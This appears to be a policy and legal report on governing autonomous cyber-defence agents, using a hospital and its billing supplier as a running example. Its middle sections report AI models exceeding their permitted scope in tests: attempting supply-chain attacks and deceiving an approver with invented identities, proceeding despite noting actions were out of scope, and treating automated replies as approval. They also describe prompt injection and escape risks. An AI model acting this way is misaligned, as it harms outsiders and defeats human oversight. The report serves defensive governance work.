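The case for letting an agent act without approval is strongest where damage happens faster than a person can respond. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a paper from the Balsillie School of International Affairs in Canada, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) give the example of an electricity grid that may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading. They call the mismatch between such deadlines and human decision-making the "governance latency gap". A hospital faces a similar problem with malware that wipes or encrypts files, because it may lose more data with each minute of review.

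An attack as a whole usually takes longer. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and the median was about 15 hours. A ten-minute review would have lasted about 3% as long as the fastest run. Lohn and colleagues also noted that large data transfers take time, and that automated attackers may work slowly to avoid detection.

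These times suggest that a defender who detects an intrusion early often has time to ask a person, and that instant action is most needed near the end, when the attacker starts to do damage. They do not show how long a defender would have in a real attack, because the testers had disabled the models' safeguards and an intruder might begin with stolen passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also cautioned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

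Yazdinejad and colleagues would let agents act alone inside an "autonomy envelope", a written set of limits that the operator approves beforehand. The envelope lists the permitted actions, the systems that the agent must never alter by itself, how long an action may last before a person must renew it, and a safe state to fall back on if something fails. The agent must hand over to a person if the action has run too long, confidence is too low, the risk is too high, or the effects on outsiders are too large. If it receives no authorisation, it continues with reduced powers.

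The condition about outsiders addresses a fault in the hospital's decision rule, which ignores harm to the supplier and so would isolate the server too readily. A person should decide once that harm becomes large. Yazdinejad and colleagues argue for machine-speed defence, but they list effects on another organisation's systems as a trigger for human decision. Their proposal would usually require a person to decide before the hospital's agent had the supplier's server isolated.

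The Five Eyes agencies are more cautious, advising organisations to use LLM-based agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. They want human approval before high-impact actions, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records, where errors could do serious damage. For high-stakes actions, they recommend that several agents agree and a person also approves. They also say that an agent should stop and ask in uncertain situations.

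Both approaches would require a person to approve isolating the supplier's server. They differ on the hospital's own network. Yazdinejad and colleagues would let an agent isolate part of it automatically. Taken literally, the Five Eyes advice would rule this out in most hospitals, since few of their systems are low-risk. That seems too strict for an agent that locks stolen accounts or cuts off a laptop that is encrypting files, because waiting is also dangerous. The advice covers agents in general and does not address the harm that a delayed defence can cause.

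Neither document reports tests that would settle the question. Yazdinejad and colleagues do not give values for their thresholds, their grid scenario is invented, and they describe fully autonomous defence as largely conceptual or at an early stage. For now, a sensible division is to let agents take quick, reversible steps on their owner's systems but require a human decision before they disrupt anyone else's. The supplier can make that decision in advance by agreeing to the emergency powers described earlier.

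### Evidence that agents exceed their permitted scope

These arrangements depend on agents staying within their limits. Two sets of results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cast doubt on whether agents will do so, although both concern agents told to attack simulated networks rather than defend real ones.

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a test in which seven models attempted a security challenge in 122 runs. The testers had left internet access open so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against harmful cyber activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs.

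In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into publicly used software and invented identities to persuade the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The test conditions explain part of this behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several off-limits systems, but it did not specify how the agents could use the internet. However, some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly.

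Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested whether it would also take unsanctioned action when asked to complete a cyber evaluation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing the agents did could reach a real system. The filters were off again. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that the GPT-5.5 result came from a smaller set of tests.

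AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed such attacks. In some cases its reasoning identified an action as out of scope, but it went ahead anyway, for instance on the grounds that the action was harmless. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

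The models ranked the other way round in OpenAI's own test. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Clears Robot Checks*. The two tests used different tasks, so the results do not contradict each other, but they show that a model can behave perfectly in one setting and badly in another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

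These percentages can't be used to predict how often a hospital's agent would exceed its authority, because the hospital would normally keep the filters on and its agent would have a different task. But a defensive agent also has a goal that its limits may prevent it from reaching. If it is told to end the attack but is not allowed to touch the billing server, it might find a supplier's password in an old email and use it. AISI did not test this situation, but its results give the hospital good reason not to rely on instructions alone.

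### Why limits need enforcement outside the model

A language model reads a limit in its prompt alongside its other input, including the attack logs. It may misunderstand the limit, give more weight to its goal, or follow a prompt injection that contradicts it. A separate program, like the monitor in Agent Trust Infrastructure, applies the limit whatever reasons the model gives. AISI concluded from its August findings that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

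The hospital's agent should therefore send each request to a program that checks it against the current grant. Only that program should hold the passwords and keys, following Kasselman and colleagues' rule that the model must never have access to them. The Five Eyes agencies add that agents must not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs of their actions. The supplier should also run its own check, because it cannot inspect the hospital's.

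Human approval needs the same protection. In the simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If the hospital's agent can decide what counts as approval, it might accept an out-of-office message. The analyst should instead sign an approval for one action on one server, and the checking program should verify her signature before it sends the request.

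External limits work only on routes that the owner has thought to guard. In the July test, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so the agents could reach real people without breaking out of their test environment. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how AISI later restricted internet access and added monitoring during tests. AISI has also warned that such barriers and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping them. A checking program will pass a permitted request even if the agent is wrong about the attack, so the hospital also needs a way to stop the agent.

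### Stopping one agent or a whole partner

In October 2026 the British government announced work on ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* quotes an executive at the identity company Okta who says everyone wants a "big red button" for rogue agents. A single button is not enough when an agent works across organisations, because the hospital can shut down its agent but the supplier can only refuse the agent's requests.

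| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking one agent | New requests from that agent, once the receivers know | Actions already taken, and any helper agents whose tokens still work |
| Revoking a partner | Every request from that organisation's agents | No way to receive genuine warnings from that partner automatically |
| Rate limit | Actions beyond a set number in a given period | Mistakes within that number |
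| Circuit breaker | Further actions of a certain kind after a warning sign, such as three isolations in ten minutes | Actions taken before the warning sign |

If only one agent has gone wrong, the supplier should revoke that agent alone. It should revoke the whole hospital only if it can no longer trust any of the hospital's agents, for example because an attacker has taken over the hospital's certificate authority. It should then keep a telephone line open for warnings from people.

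The hospital should end the agent's program as well as revoke its credentials, and do the same for any helpers. Revocation alone may take effect slowly. Suppose the agent takes 10 actions a minute, using tokens that last 60 minutes and that nobody can recall. If it received a new token just before the hospital revoked its access, it could take up to 600 more actions. With 5-minute tokens, it could take up to 50. A limit of one action a minute would reduce these figures to 60 and 5.

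With 5-minute tokens, the agent loses its authority within five minutes if the attack disables the server that issues them. The hospital could accept this risk for actions that affect the supplier and use longer-lived permissions on its own firewall, where it can cut off the agent directly.

In the incident that AISI reported in August, most of the delay was in detecting the problem. The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July, but the security team did not receive an alert until the morning of the 28th. The team then ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. A faster stop button would have made little difference to what happened before the alert. Rate limits and circuit breakers are useful because they work even when nobody has noticed a problem.

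An attacker who learns what triggers a circuit breaker could set it off on purpose and leave the hospital undefended. The breaker should therefore reduce the agent's powers rather than shut it down. The agent could keep raising alerts and blocking addresses at the hospital's firewall, but send no more requests to the supplier until a person has reviewed the case and reset the breaker.

Stopping an agent does not reverse what it has already done. If the hospital shuts down its agent while the billing server is isolated, the server may stay disconnected because that agent was supposed to end the isolation. The time limit on the isolation should therefore run on the supplier's system, which can restore the connection without a message from the hospital.

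### When many defenders act on one false warning

Limits on each agent do not prevent an outage if many agents make the same mistake at once. Suppose 40 hospitals use the billing company and subscribe to the same threat-indicator service, which wrongly lists the company's server as malicious. Each hospital's agent blocks the server's address at its own firewall. Each block is quick, reversible and within the agent's authority. Together, the blocks cut the company off from all its hospital clients, although no agent has touched its server.

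Many hospitals are much more likely to block the server by mistake on the same night if their agents rely on a shared source. If each agent independently made this mistake on 1% of nights, an average of 0.4 hospitals would block the server each night, and all 40 would almost never do so together. If the mistake instead came from a shared service that was wrong on 1% of nights, the average would still be 0.4, but all 40 would block the server together about once every hundred nights. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers. No agent chose to act in that case, but the error spread widely because many organisations relied on the same software.

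Even when each agent follows the decision rule correctly, acting together can be worse than waiting. In another invented example, each hospital would lose $5,000 by waiting if the attack were real, and p is 0.5. Cutting off one hospital costs $2,000 because the company's staff can process its invoices by hand. Each agent acts because pL is $2,500, which is more than $2,000. But staff cannot process invoices by hand for all 40 hospitals, and a complete stoppage costs $200,000. Waiting would have cost the hospitals a total of $100,000 on average.

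Agents may then treat one another's reactions as evidence. If an agent sees that 20 other hospitals have blocked the server, it may raise its estimate of p, even though all 20 relied on the same indicator. The Five Eyes agencies warn more generally that a single error or compromised agent can cause cascading failures when other agents trust its output. Each warning should name its original source, so that agents count independent observations rather than repeated reports.

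The hospitals can also limit how many of them act at once. A few could block the server immediately while the others wait for the company or an analyst to confirm the attack. Or they could list shared services that no agent may cut off completely without a human decision, and block only the suspicious logins until someone decides. Yazdinejad and colleagues recommend that operators notify neighbours their automated actions may affect, which would give the company a chance to correct the error before the blocks spread. These measures require a shared count of who has acted, and the hospitals that wait would be exposed for longer if the warning were true.

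## What data may defensive agents share across organisations?

A warning helps the billing company only if it contains enough detail for the company to find the attack in its own systems. Much of that detail concerns people, such as the employees whose passwords the attacker stole. The hospital cannot take the data back once its agent has sent it. Reid and colleagues point out that leaked data reaches the other organisation without the obligations that applied to it, such as the limits of a customer's consent or a promise of confidentiality. The hospital therefore has to decide before an attack what its agent may send.

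### What the hospital's warning might contain

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A single warning can contain both personal data and purely technical facts.

| Item | Is it personal data? | Does the supplier need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Address of the supplier's own server | Usually not, because it identifies a company's machine | Yes |
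| Address of an employee's home connection | Usually, if someone can link it to her by lawful means | Only if the attacker used it |
| Hospital username | Yes | Only if it cannot find the affected sessions otherwise |
| Login times | Yes, when linked to an account | Yes, to check its own records |
| Fingerprint of a malicious file | Usually not | Yes, if the file may be on the server |
| Extract from a message | Often, because it may identify the writer, the recipient or a patient | Rarely; a malicious link or file fingerprint is usually enough |
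| Patient's name or record number | Yes, and usually health data as well | Hardly ever |

Data that identifies nobody by itself can identify someone when combined with other data. For example, the supplier can use its own records to look up who logged in at 02:14:07. A count, such as 27 suspicious logins between 01:40 and 01:55, reveals much less.

### Internet addresses after *Breyer*

In *Breyer*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2016) ruled that a dynamic internet address, which changes with each new connection, is personal data for a website operator that has legal means of identifying the visitor with the internet provider's help. Patrick Breyer had asked the German courts to stop federal websites from storing visitors' addresses, which the sites kept to prevent attacks and help prosecute attackers. Only Breyer's provider could link such an address to him. In Germany, however,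 an operator could apparently turn to the authorities after a cyber attack to have them obtain that information from the provider.

An attack can therefore make it possible to identify the person behind an address, which makes the address personal data. The hospital's agent should treat an outside address as personal data unless it clearly belongs to an organisation's server.

The ruling does not stop defenders from using IP addresses. The Court accepted that website operators may have a legitimate interest in keeping their sites running, and it rejected a reading of German law that left no room to weigh this interest against visitors' rights.

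### Pseudonyms after *EDPS v SRB*

The hospital could replace each username with a code and keep the list that links codes to names. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation. The Court of Justice considered the status of such data in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each with a random code that only the SRB could link to a person. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte might receive their data.

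The ruling has several consequences for an organisation that shares coded data:

- The data normally remains personal for the sender, which holds the key.
- It may not be personal for the recipient, provided that the recipient cannot undo the coding or identify people in another way, such as by cross-checking. A means of identification does not count if it is illegal or would take disproportionate time, cost and labour.
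- If the recipient passes the data to someone who could reasonably identify the people, the data is personal for that transfer and for whatever the new recipient does with it.
- The sender must tell people who may receive their data when it collects the data from them. As the Court of Justice explained in its press summary, this duty does not depend on whether the recipient can identify anyone.

The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which the Court of Justice interprets in the same way as the GDPR. The Court sent the SRB's case back to the lower court, so it may not be over.

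The billing company is in a different position from Deloitte because it has its own login records. If the hospital's agent reports that account A17 logged in at 02:14:07, the billing company can probably find the username within seconds, so the code does little to hide the employee. A group of unrelated companies that receives only the code and a description of the attack may be unable to identify anyone. But an agent might need only minutes to search several sets of logs that would take an analyst days. Because the legal test takes account of available technology, data that is anonymous to a recipient relying on human analysts may be personal data for one with a capable agent. This is an inference from the test, since the Court did not consider agents.

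EU lawmakers are now revising these rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. According to Mondaq's *EU Omnibus*, the European Commission's proposal would have made clear in the definition of personal data that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another, and would have let the Commission set criteria for pseudonymised data. The EU's data protection regulators objected, saying the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

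The member states announced their position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the current definition and adds an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data is personal. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Digital Rulebook* (2026), considers the new article consistent with the SRB ruling and with the regulators' draft guidelines on anonymisation. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports the much more critical view that internet addresses and user IDs would regularly fall outside the GDPR. The two accounts may differ because a new article can change how an unchanged definition works in practice. Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only after Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the changes become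 law, the hospital must follow the current rules.

### Legal basis and Recital 49

The hospital needs a legal basis for sending personal data. A private hospital would probably rely on legitimate interest. According to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut*, the organisation must pursue a defined interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not override it.

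"Stopping an intruder from using this server to log in to hospital accounts" is an interest specific and current enough to test, whereas "improving security" is too vague. Usernames are necessary only if the supplier cannot find the sessions without them. The balance should usually favour a warning that helps protect the employees' own accounts, but not one that also lists all their other activity that week.

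Recital 49, an explanatory passage in the GDPR, supports the first part of this test. It treats processing that is strictly necessary and proportionate for network security as a legitimate interest, and gives preventing unauthorised access as an example. The other two parts still apply. A public hospital cannot rely on legitimate interest when it performs its public tasks, so it would need to base the processing on a legal duty or a public task set out in law.

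The Council's text would add an Article 88 bis on using personal data to develop and operate AI systems, which could cover defensive agents. According to European Law Blog, the three-part test would formally remain, but lawmakers would decide in advance part of what organisations must now show case by case. Defenders would gain little, because Recital 49 already recognises their interest. An agent that sent a list of patients with its warning would presumably still fail the necessity test.

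Using health data also requires an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR, which otherwise prohibits it. None of the exceptions covers network security in general, so the hospital should keep all patient data out of automatic warnings.

Regulators have so far said little specifically about defensive agents. The UK Information Commissioner's Office published its early thinking on AI agents in January 2026 and stressed that organisations remain responsible for data protection when they use these agents.

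### Limits on use, storage and transfer

The supplier may use the hospital's login records to find the intruder, but not to work out which employees log in late. An agent makes such reuse easier because it can search old warnings to answer any question. The agreement should therefore name the permitted uses, and the supplier's software should prevent agents that do other work from reading the records.

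Minimisation means sending no more than the purpose requires. For example, if the hospital wants the supplier to end three sessions, the agent should not attach the whole night's login file.

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period for security data. The hospital and supplier might delete usernames 30 days after they close an incident but keep the fingerprint of the attacker's software for years. They would have to delete the usernames from the agent's stored memory as well as from the original message. Removing one person's record from a model trained on the data may be difficult, so it is safer to keep names out of training data.

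If the supplier is outside the European Economic Area, the hospital needs a lawful way to transfer the data. The European Commission has recognised some countries' data protection as adequate, so data can be transferred there. For other countries, organisations often sign standard contractual clauses and check whether local law undermines them. The GDPR also has exceptions for specific situations, but a continuous automatic feed fits them poorly. The hospital's agent might also send raw logs to a language model hosted abroad before it has produced any warning, and the hospital could easily overlook that transfer.

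The hospital should also list security partners as possible recipients in its privacy notice to staff. After *EDPS v SRB*, it should do this even if it plans to send partners only coded data.

### Controllers and processors

The GDPR assigns duties according to who makes the decisions. A controller determines why and how to process personal data, joint controllers determine this together, and a processor acts on a controller's instructions. An agent cannot hold any of these roles, so the duties fall on the organisations involved.

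| Arrangement | Likely roles | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital warns the supplier, which decides how to protect its own server | Separate controllers | Each needs its own legal basis and is responsible for its own copy |
| A security company runs the hospital's agent on the hospital's instructions | The hospital is the controller and the company its processor | They need a contract that limits what the company does with the data |
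| Hospitals and suppliers design a common system that scores suspicious accounts | Probably joint controllers for the scoring | They must agree who handles which duties, and people can exercise their rights against any of them |

The billing company can have two roles at once. It normally acts as the hospital's processor when it handles patient invoices, but as a controller when it investigates an attack on its own server. Each company's role depends more on what it does with the data than on what the contract calls it. If the security company decides to train its own product on the hospital's logs, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

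### Automatic suspension of a person's account

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An agent that locks an employee's account without human approval clearly meets the first condition, and it would still do so if a person approved every suspension without looking. In a 2023 case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

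A suspension probably has a significant effect if it makes an agency nurse lose a week of shifts or stops a patient from arranging urgent treatment, but probably not if it only locks an office worker's account for 20 minutes and the help desk then calls.

If Article 22 applies, the hospital may suspend the account automatically only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An employee can seldom refuse her employer freely, so her consent is a weak basis. Under Recital 71, a law might authorise such decisions to keep a service secure, but the recital does not itself authorise them. The hospital can avoid most of the difficulty by keeping automatic locks short and having an analyst with the power to reverse them decide whether to extend them.

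A warning to another organisation can also raise this issue. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied on it heavily. Suppose the hospital's agent tells the supplier that a contractor's account is "95% likely to be compromised", and the supplier's agent suspends the contractor on that basis alone. By analogy, the hospital's score might count as a decision under Article 22, even though the hospital did not suspend the contractor itself. To reduce this risk, the hospital should send evidence instead of a bare score, and the supplier should check that evidence.

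The Commission also proposed changes to Article 22, but an early Council draft appeared to have removed them, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

### Sharing under NIS2, DORA and the US Act

NIS2, the EU directive on the cybersecurity of important organisations, covers many hospitals. Article 29 requires member states to ensure that the organisations it covers can voluntarily exchange threat indicators and other security information. Sharing groups may include suppliers and use automated tools, so a group of hospitals could include their billing company and let agents exchange warnings. Covered organisations must tell their national authority when they join or leave a group. According to one of the directive's recitals, security work may require personal data such as internet addresses, email addresses and time stamps.

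Article 45 of DORA, the EU regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms, similarly lets these firms exchange threat information within trusted communities. The exchange must follow rules that protect business confidentiality and personal data and respect competition law. Each sharing arrangement must define who may take part and, where appropriate, how technology suppliers are involved. Article 45 would be relevant to a bank's agent but not to the hospital's.

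Both provisions encourage organisations to set up sharing groups, but neither requires them to send a particular warning or exempts them from the GDPR. The hospital still has to ask whether the supplier needs each username.

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires a company, before sharing a threat indicator, to remove any information that it knows identifies a specific person and that does not directly relate to the threat. The company can review each indicator or use a technical tool configured to remove such information. The tool suits an agent better. A stolen username could stay in the indicator if it relates directly to the attack. US government guidance from 2016 says that the names of people who received a phishing email should usually be removed and that health information is unlikely to be directly related to a threat.

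The duty depends on what the company "knows", which is unclear when only its agent has read the log. A US hospital would be wise to configure its filter as if the hospital knew everything in the log. During the Act's lapse, companies could still share threat information, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*. The law firm advised them to document their reasons for sharing and to check foreign privacy laws, because a warning that satisfies the Act may still breach the GDPR.

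### Tokens, separate memories and filters

The hospital can't rely on the language model to keep information private. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may not recognise which information is private to their own organisation, partly because models are trained to work for a single user. They recommend several technical measures.

With placeholder tokens, the model receives a stand-in such as USER_1, and separate software stores the real value. Just before a message is sent, that software fills in only the values that the recipient is allowed to receive. A prompt injection then cannot make the model reveal a name it never received. The rest of the message may still identify someone, for example if the model writes that USER_1 was the only pharmacist on duty.

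The agent can also keep a separate working memory for each partner, so that details from a conversation with a laboratory do not end up in a message to the billing company. This does not help if the hospital puts data that a partner does not need into that partner's memory, or if two partners compare what they have received.

A filter can check outgoing messages for usernames, record numbers and other identifiers. It finds fixed formats more reliably than descriptions in ordinary language, and it protects only the channels it runs on. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs in which a prompt injection made an agent open a new chat connection to an attacker. The hospital should therefore restrict its agent to listed channels. It should also test the agent in long conversations, where a partner might extract information a little at a time.

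If personal data still leaks, the hospital may have to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours. According to Lewis Silkin, the Council wants to extend this deadline to 96 hours and require notification only if a high risk to people is likely. Reid and colleagues advise partners to agree beforehand how they will respond jointly to a leak.

### Private matching

Sometimes two organisations only need to know whether the same suspicious IP address appears in both their records. Exchanging hashes of their lists gives the addresses weak protection. IPv4, the older and still common format, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, so an ordinary computer could hash them all and compare the results with a list to recover its addresses.

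Private matching, also called private set intersection, avoids this by adding secrets. In one version, the hospital chooses a secret number *a* and the supplier a secret number *b*. They then proceed as follows:

1. The hospital converts each address *x* into a value h(x) in a mathematical system where raising to a power is easy but reversing it is impractical. It sends h(x)^a.
2. The supplier raises each value to its own power and returns h(x)^(ab), in the same order.
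3. The supplier also sends h(y)^b for each address *y* on its list, and the hospital raises these to the power *a*, which gives h(y)^(ab).
4. The hospital compares the two sets of results. Equal values mean that both lists contain the same address.

The hospital learns which of its addresses are on the supplier's list but cannot read the rest of that list. Each organisation also learns how long the other's list is. A dishonest hospital could submit guesses, such as the home addresses of people it wanted to know about, so the supplier needs to limit how many entries and queries the hospital can submit. Private matching also cannot show whether a match indicates a real attack, because both organisations may have copied the same false indicator.

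### Federated learning and Swift's trial with 13 banks

In federated learning, several organisations train a common model without pooling their records. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends a coordinator only the changes to the model. The coordinator combines these changes and returns an improved model for the next round. Hospitals could use this to learn to recognise stolen logins without exchanging login records.

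An attacker who sees the shared model changes may still be able to work out whether a particular record was in the training set, or even reconstruct parts of the data. Encrypted averaging hides each organisation's contribution from the coordinator. Adding noise makes individual records harder to detect, but too much noise makes the model less accurate. A dishonest participant could also send changes that train the model to ignore that participant's attacks.

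In the fraud-detection trial mentioned earlier, Swift (2025) and 13 financial institutions tested privacy-enhancing technology that let participants check information on suspicious accounts with one another in real time. They also trained a federated model on data from ten million artificial transactions. This model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data.

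The trial shows that competing banks can organise this kind of cooperation across borders. It is weaker evidence of how well the model would work in practice, partly because it used synthetic data. Real criminals adapt, and real records contain errors that synthetic ones may lack. The choice was deliberate, as Dave and Santhanagopalan (2024) of Google Cloud, Swift's technology partner, had explained when they announced plans for a test environment. Swift's announcement gives neither detection rates nor false alarm numbers, so "twice as effective" could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions.

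Defensive agents would probably face a harder task than banks, which send payments in common message formats, because hospitals and their suppliers keep security logs in many different forms. A federated model also only helps detect suspicious activity, so the supplier would still need details of a particular session on the billing server to end it.

### Why a sharing label needs software behind it

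Security teams often use the labels of the Traffic Light Protocol to show how far recipients may pass information on. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, maintains the protocol.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
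| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

These labels work only if a person reads and respects them. A language model may omit a label from a summary or fail to follow it, as with any other limit given only as text. TLP:RED is particularly hard to apply because an agent is not an individual recipient, and everyone who uses the agent may have access to a message in its memory. The hospital should send TLP:RED information to a named person instead.

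For other labels, software outside the model has to store the label with the data and check it before each message leaves. Reid and colleagues describe taint tracing, in which a tag showing the origin of each piece of data stays with it through every later step. They propose it for tracing malicious instructions, but the same method could carry sharing labels. If the supplier's agent wrote a summary from one TLP:GREEN report and one marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT, the summary would inherit the stricter label. The disadvantage is that after a few weeks, nearly everything the agent produces might carry the strictest label, and a person would have to decide what is safe to release.

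The labels also do not cover how a recipient may use the information. An agent could obey TLP:AMBER+STRICT and still use an employee's login times to assess her work. Permitted uses, retention and deletion need separate rules that software can read, backed by a contract.

### How much evidence should the first warning contain?

The supplier needs details to check the hospital's claim against its own records, but those details often identify people. For example, the exact second of a login is good evidence of which session the attacker used, but it also makes it easy to find the employee whose account it was.

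Sharing detailed data without safeguards could also help attackers. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in its summary of the report by Lohn and colleagues, notes that training defensive agents requires detailed information about how networks are built and attacked, much of which companies treat as confidential. In the hospital's case, the attacker may already control the supplier's server and be able to read messages sent to it, so a full account of the evidence could show the attacker exactly what the hospital has noticed.

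The two organisations can reduce the conflict by disclosing evidence in stages, over a channel that does not pass through the suspect server:

| Stage | What the hospital's agent sends | When it sends it |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | The server's identifier, the type of attack, the number of logins and a 15-minute time window | At once |
| Confirmation | The exact times of two or three logins | After the supplier's agent finds unusual activity in that window |
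| Response | Identifiers for the sessions to end, and usernames only if the supplier cannot find the sessions otherwise | After the times match |

If the first warning proves wrong, the supplier has received almost no personal data. Agents could complete all three stages within seconds, so the delay would be small unless a person had to approve each stage. The hospital's security team and its data protection officer can approve in advance message formats that have fixed fields and no free text.

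This approach works poorly if the attacker has deleted the supplier's logs, because the supplier then finds nothing to confirm and the exchange stops at the first stage. In that case, the hospital's analyst should phone the supplier and decide what else to disclose.

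## Which security and AI laws bind the organisations that run these agents?

Data protection law applies to the hospital's agent because its warnings may concern people. Other laws apply because the hospital provides healthcare, because its agent is an AI system, or because a company sells that agent as software. EU lawmakers did not write any of the four main laws with defensive agents in mind, but together they cover much of what such an agent does:

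- NIS2 binds medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including healthcare, through national laws.
- DORA has applied to financial firms since 17 January 2025.
- The Cyber Resilience Act binds manufacturers of software and connected devices. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties begin on 11 December 2027.
- The AI Act binds the developers of AI systems, which it calls providers, and the organisations that use them, which it calls deployers. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk systems and do not apply yet.

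| Duty | Agent's developer | Agent owner (the hospital) | System owner (the billing company) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risk | Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027; AI Act if the agent is high-risk | NIS2, or DORA for a financial firm | The same laws, if they cover the company |
| Keep a human in charge | AI Act if high-risk | NIS2 or DORA, through management; AI Act if high-risk | NIS2 or DORA, through management |
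| Keep records | AI Act if high-risk | AI Act if high-risk; otherwise mostly indirect | Mostly indirect |
| Control suppliers | Cyber Resilience Act for components; AI Act if high-risk | NIS2 or DORA | NIS2 or DORA |
| Report incidents | Cyber Resilience Act; AI Act if high-risk | NIS2 or DORA, and the GDPR | NIS2 or DORA, and the GDPR |

The AI Act does not give an organisation a role just because it owns a system that an agent acts on. If the hospital's agent has the billing server isolated, the billing company is neither the provider nor the deployer of that agent, so it has to rely on the security laws, its written consent and its contract.

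### Is the hospital's agent high-risk?

Point 2 of the AI Act's Annex III lists as high-risk any AI system intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Point 2 does not mention hospitals. Recital 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components.

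The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply point 2 only if a system directly protects the physical integrity of infrastructure, works in one of the listed areas, and serves an organisation that a member state has identified as critical under a separate directive. The draft gives an AI honeypot (a decoy for attackers) that neutralises threats in real time as one example of a system outside point 2. An agent can therefore act against attackers, not just raise alerts, without becoming high-risk.

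The hospital's agent very probably falls outside point 2. Its autonomy makes little difference because the classification depends on a system's intended purpose. For the same reason, a developer cannot take an agent out of the high-risk category just by requiring human approval. Dividing the work among several agents would not do so either, because the European Commission would treat linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

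If the agent is not high-risk, the AI Act requires little of the hospital beyond supporting the AI literacy of the staff who operate it. This conclusion rests partly on non-binding guidance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What would change the answer

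An electricity company has more reason to doubt whether its agent falls outside the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page places cybersecurity monitoring of grid networks outside that category, but the tool it describes only alerts staff and works independently of the systems that control the physical grid. In the grid scenario by Yazdinejad and colleagues, the agent also isolates parts of the network and reroutes control traffic. They note that operators would typically forbid it to operate physical switches or change the logic of protective equipment without human authorisation.

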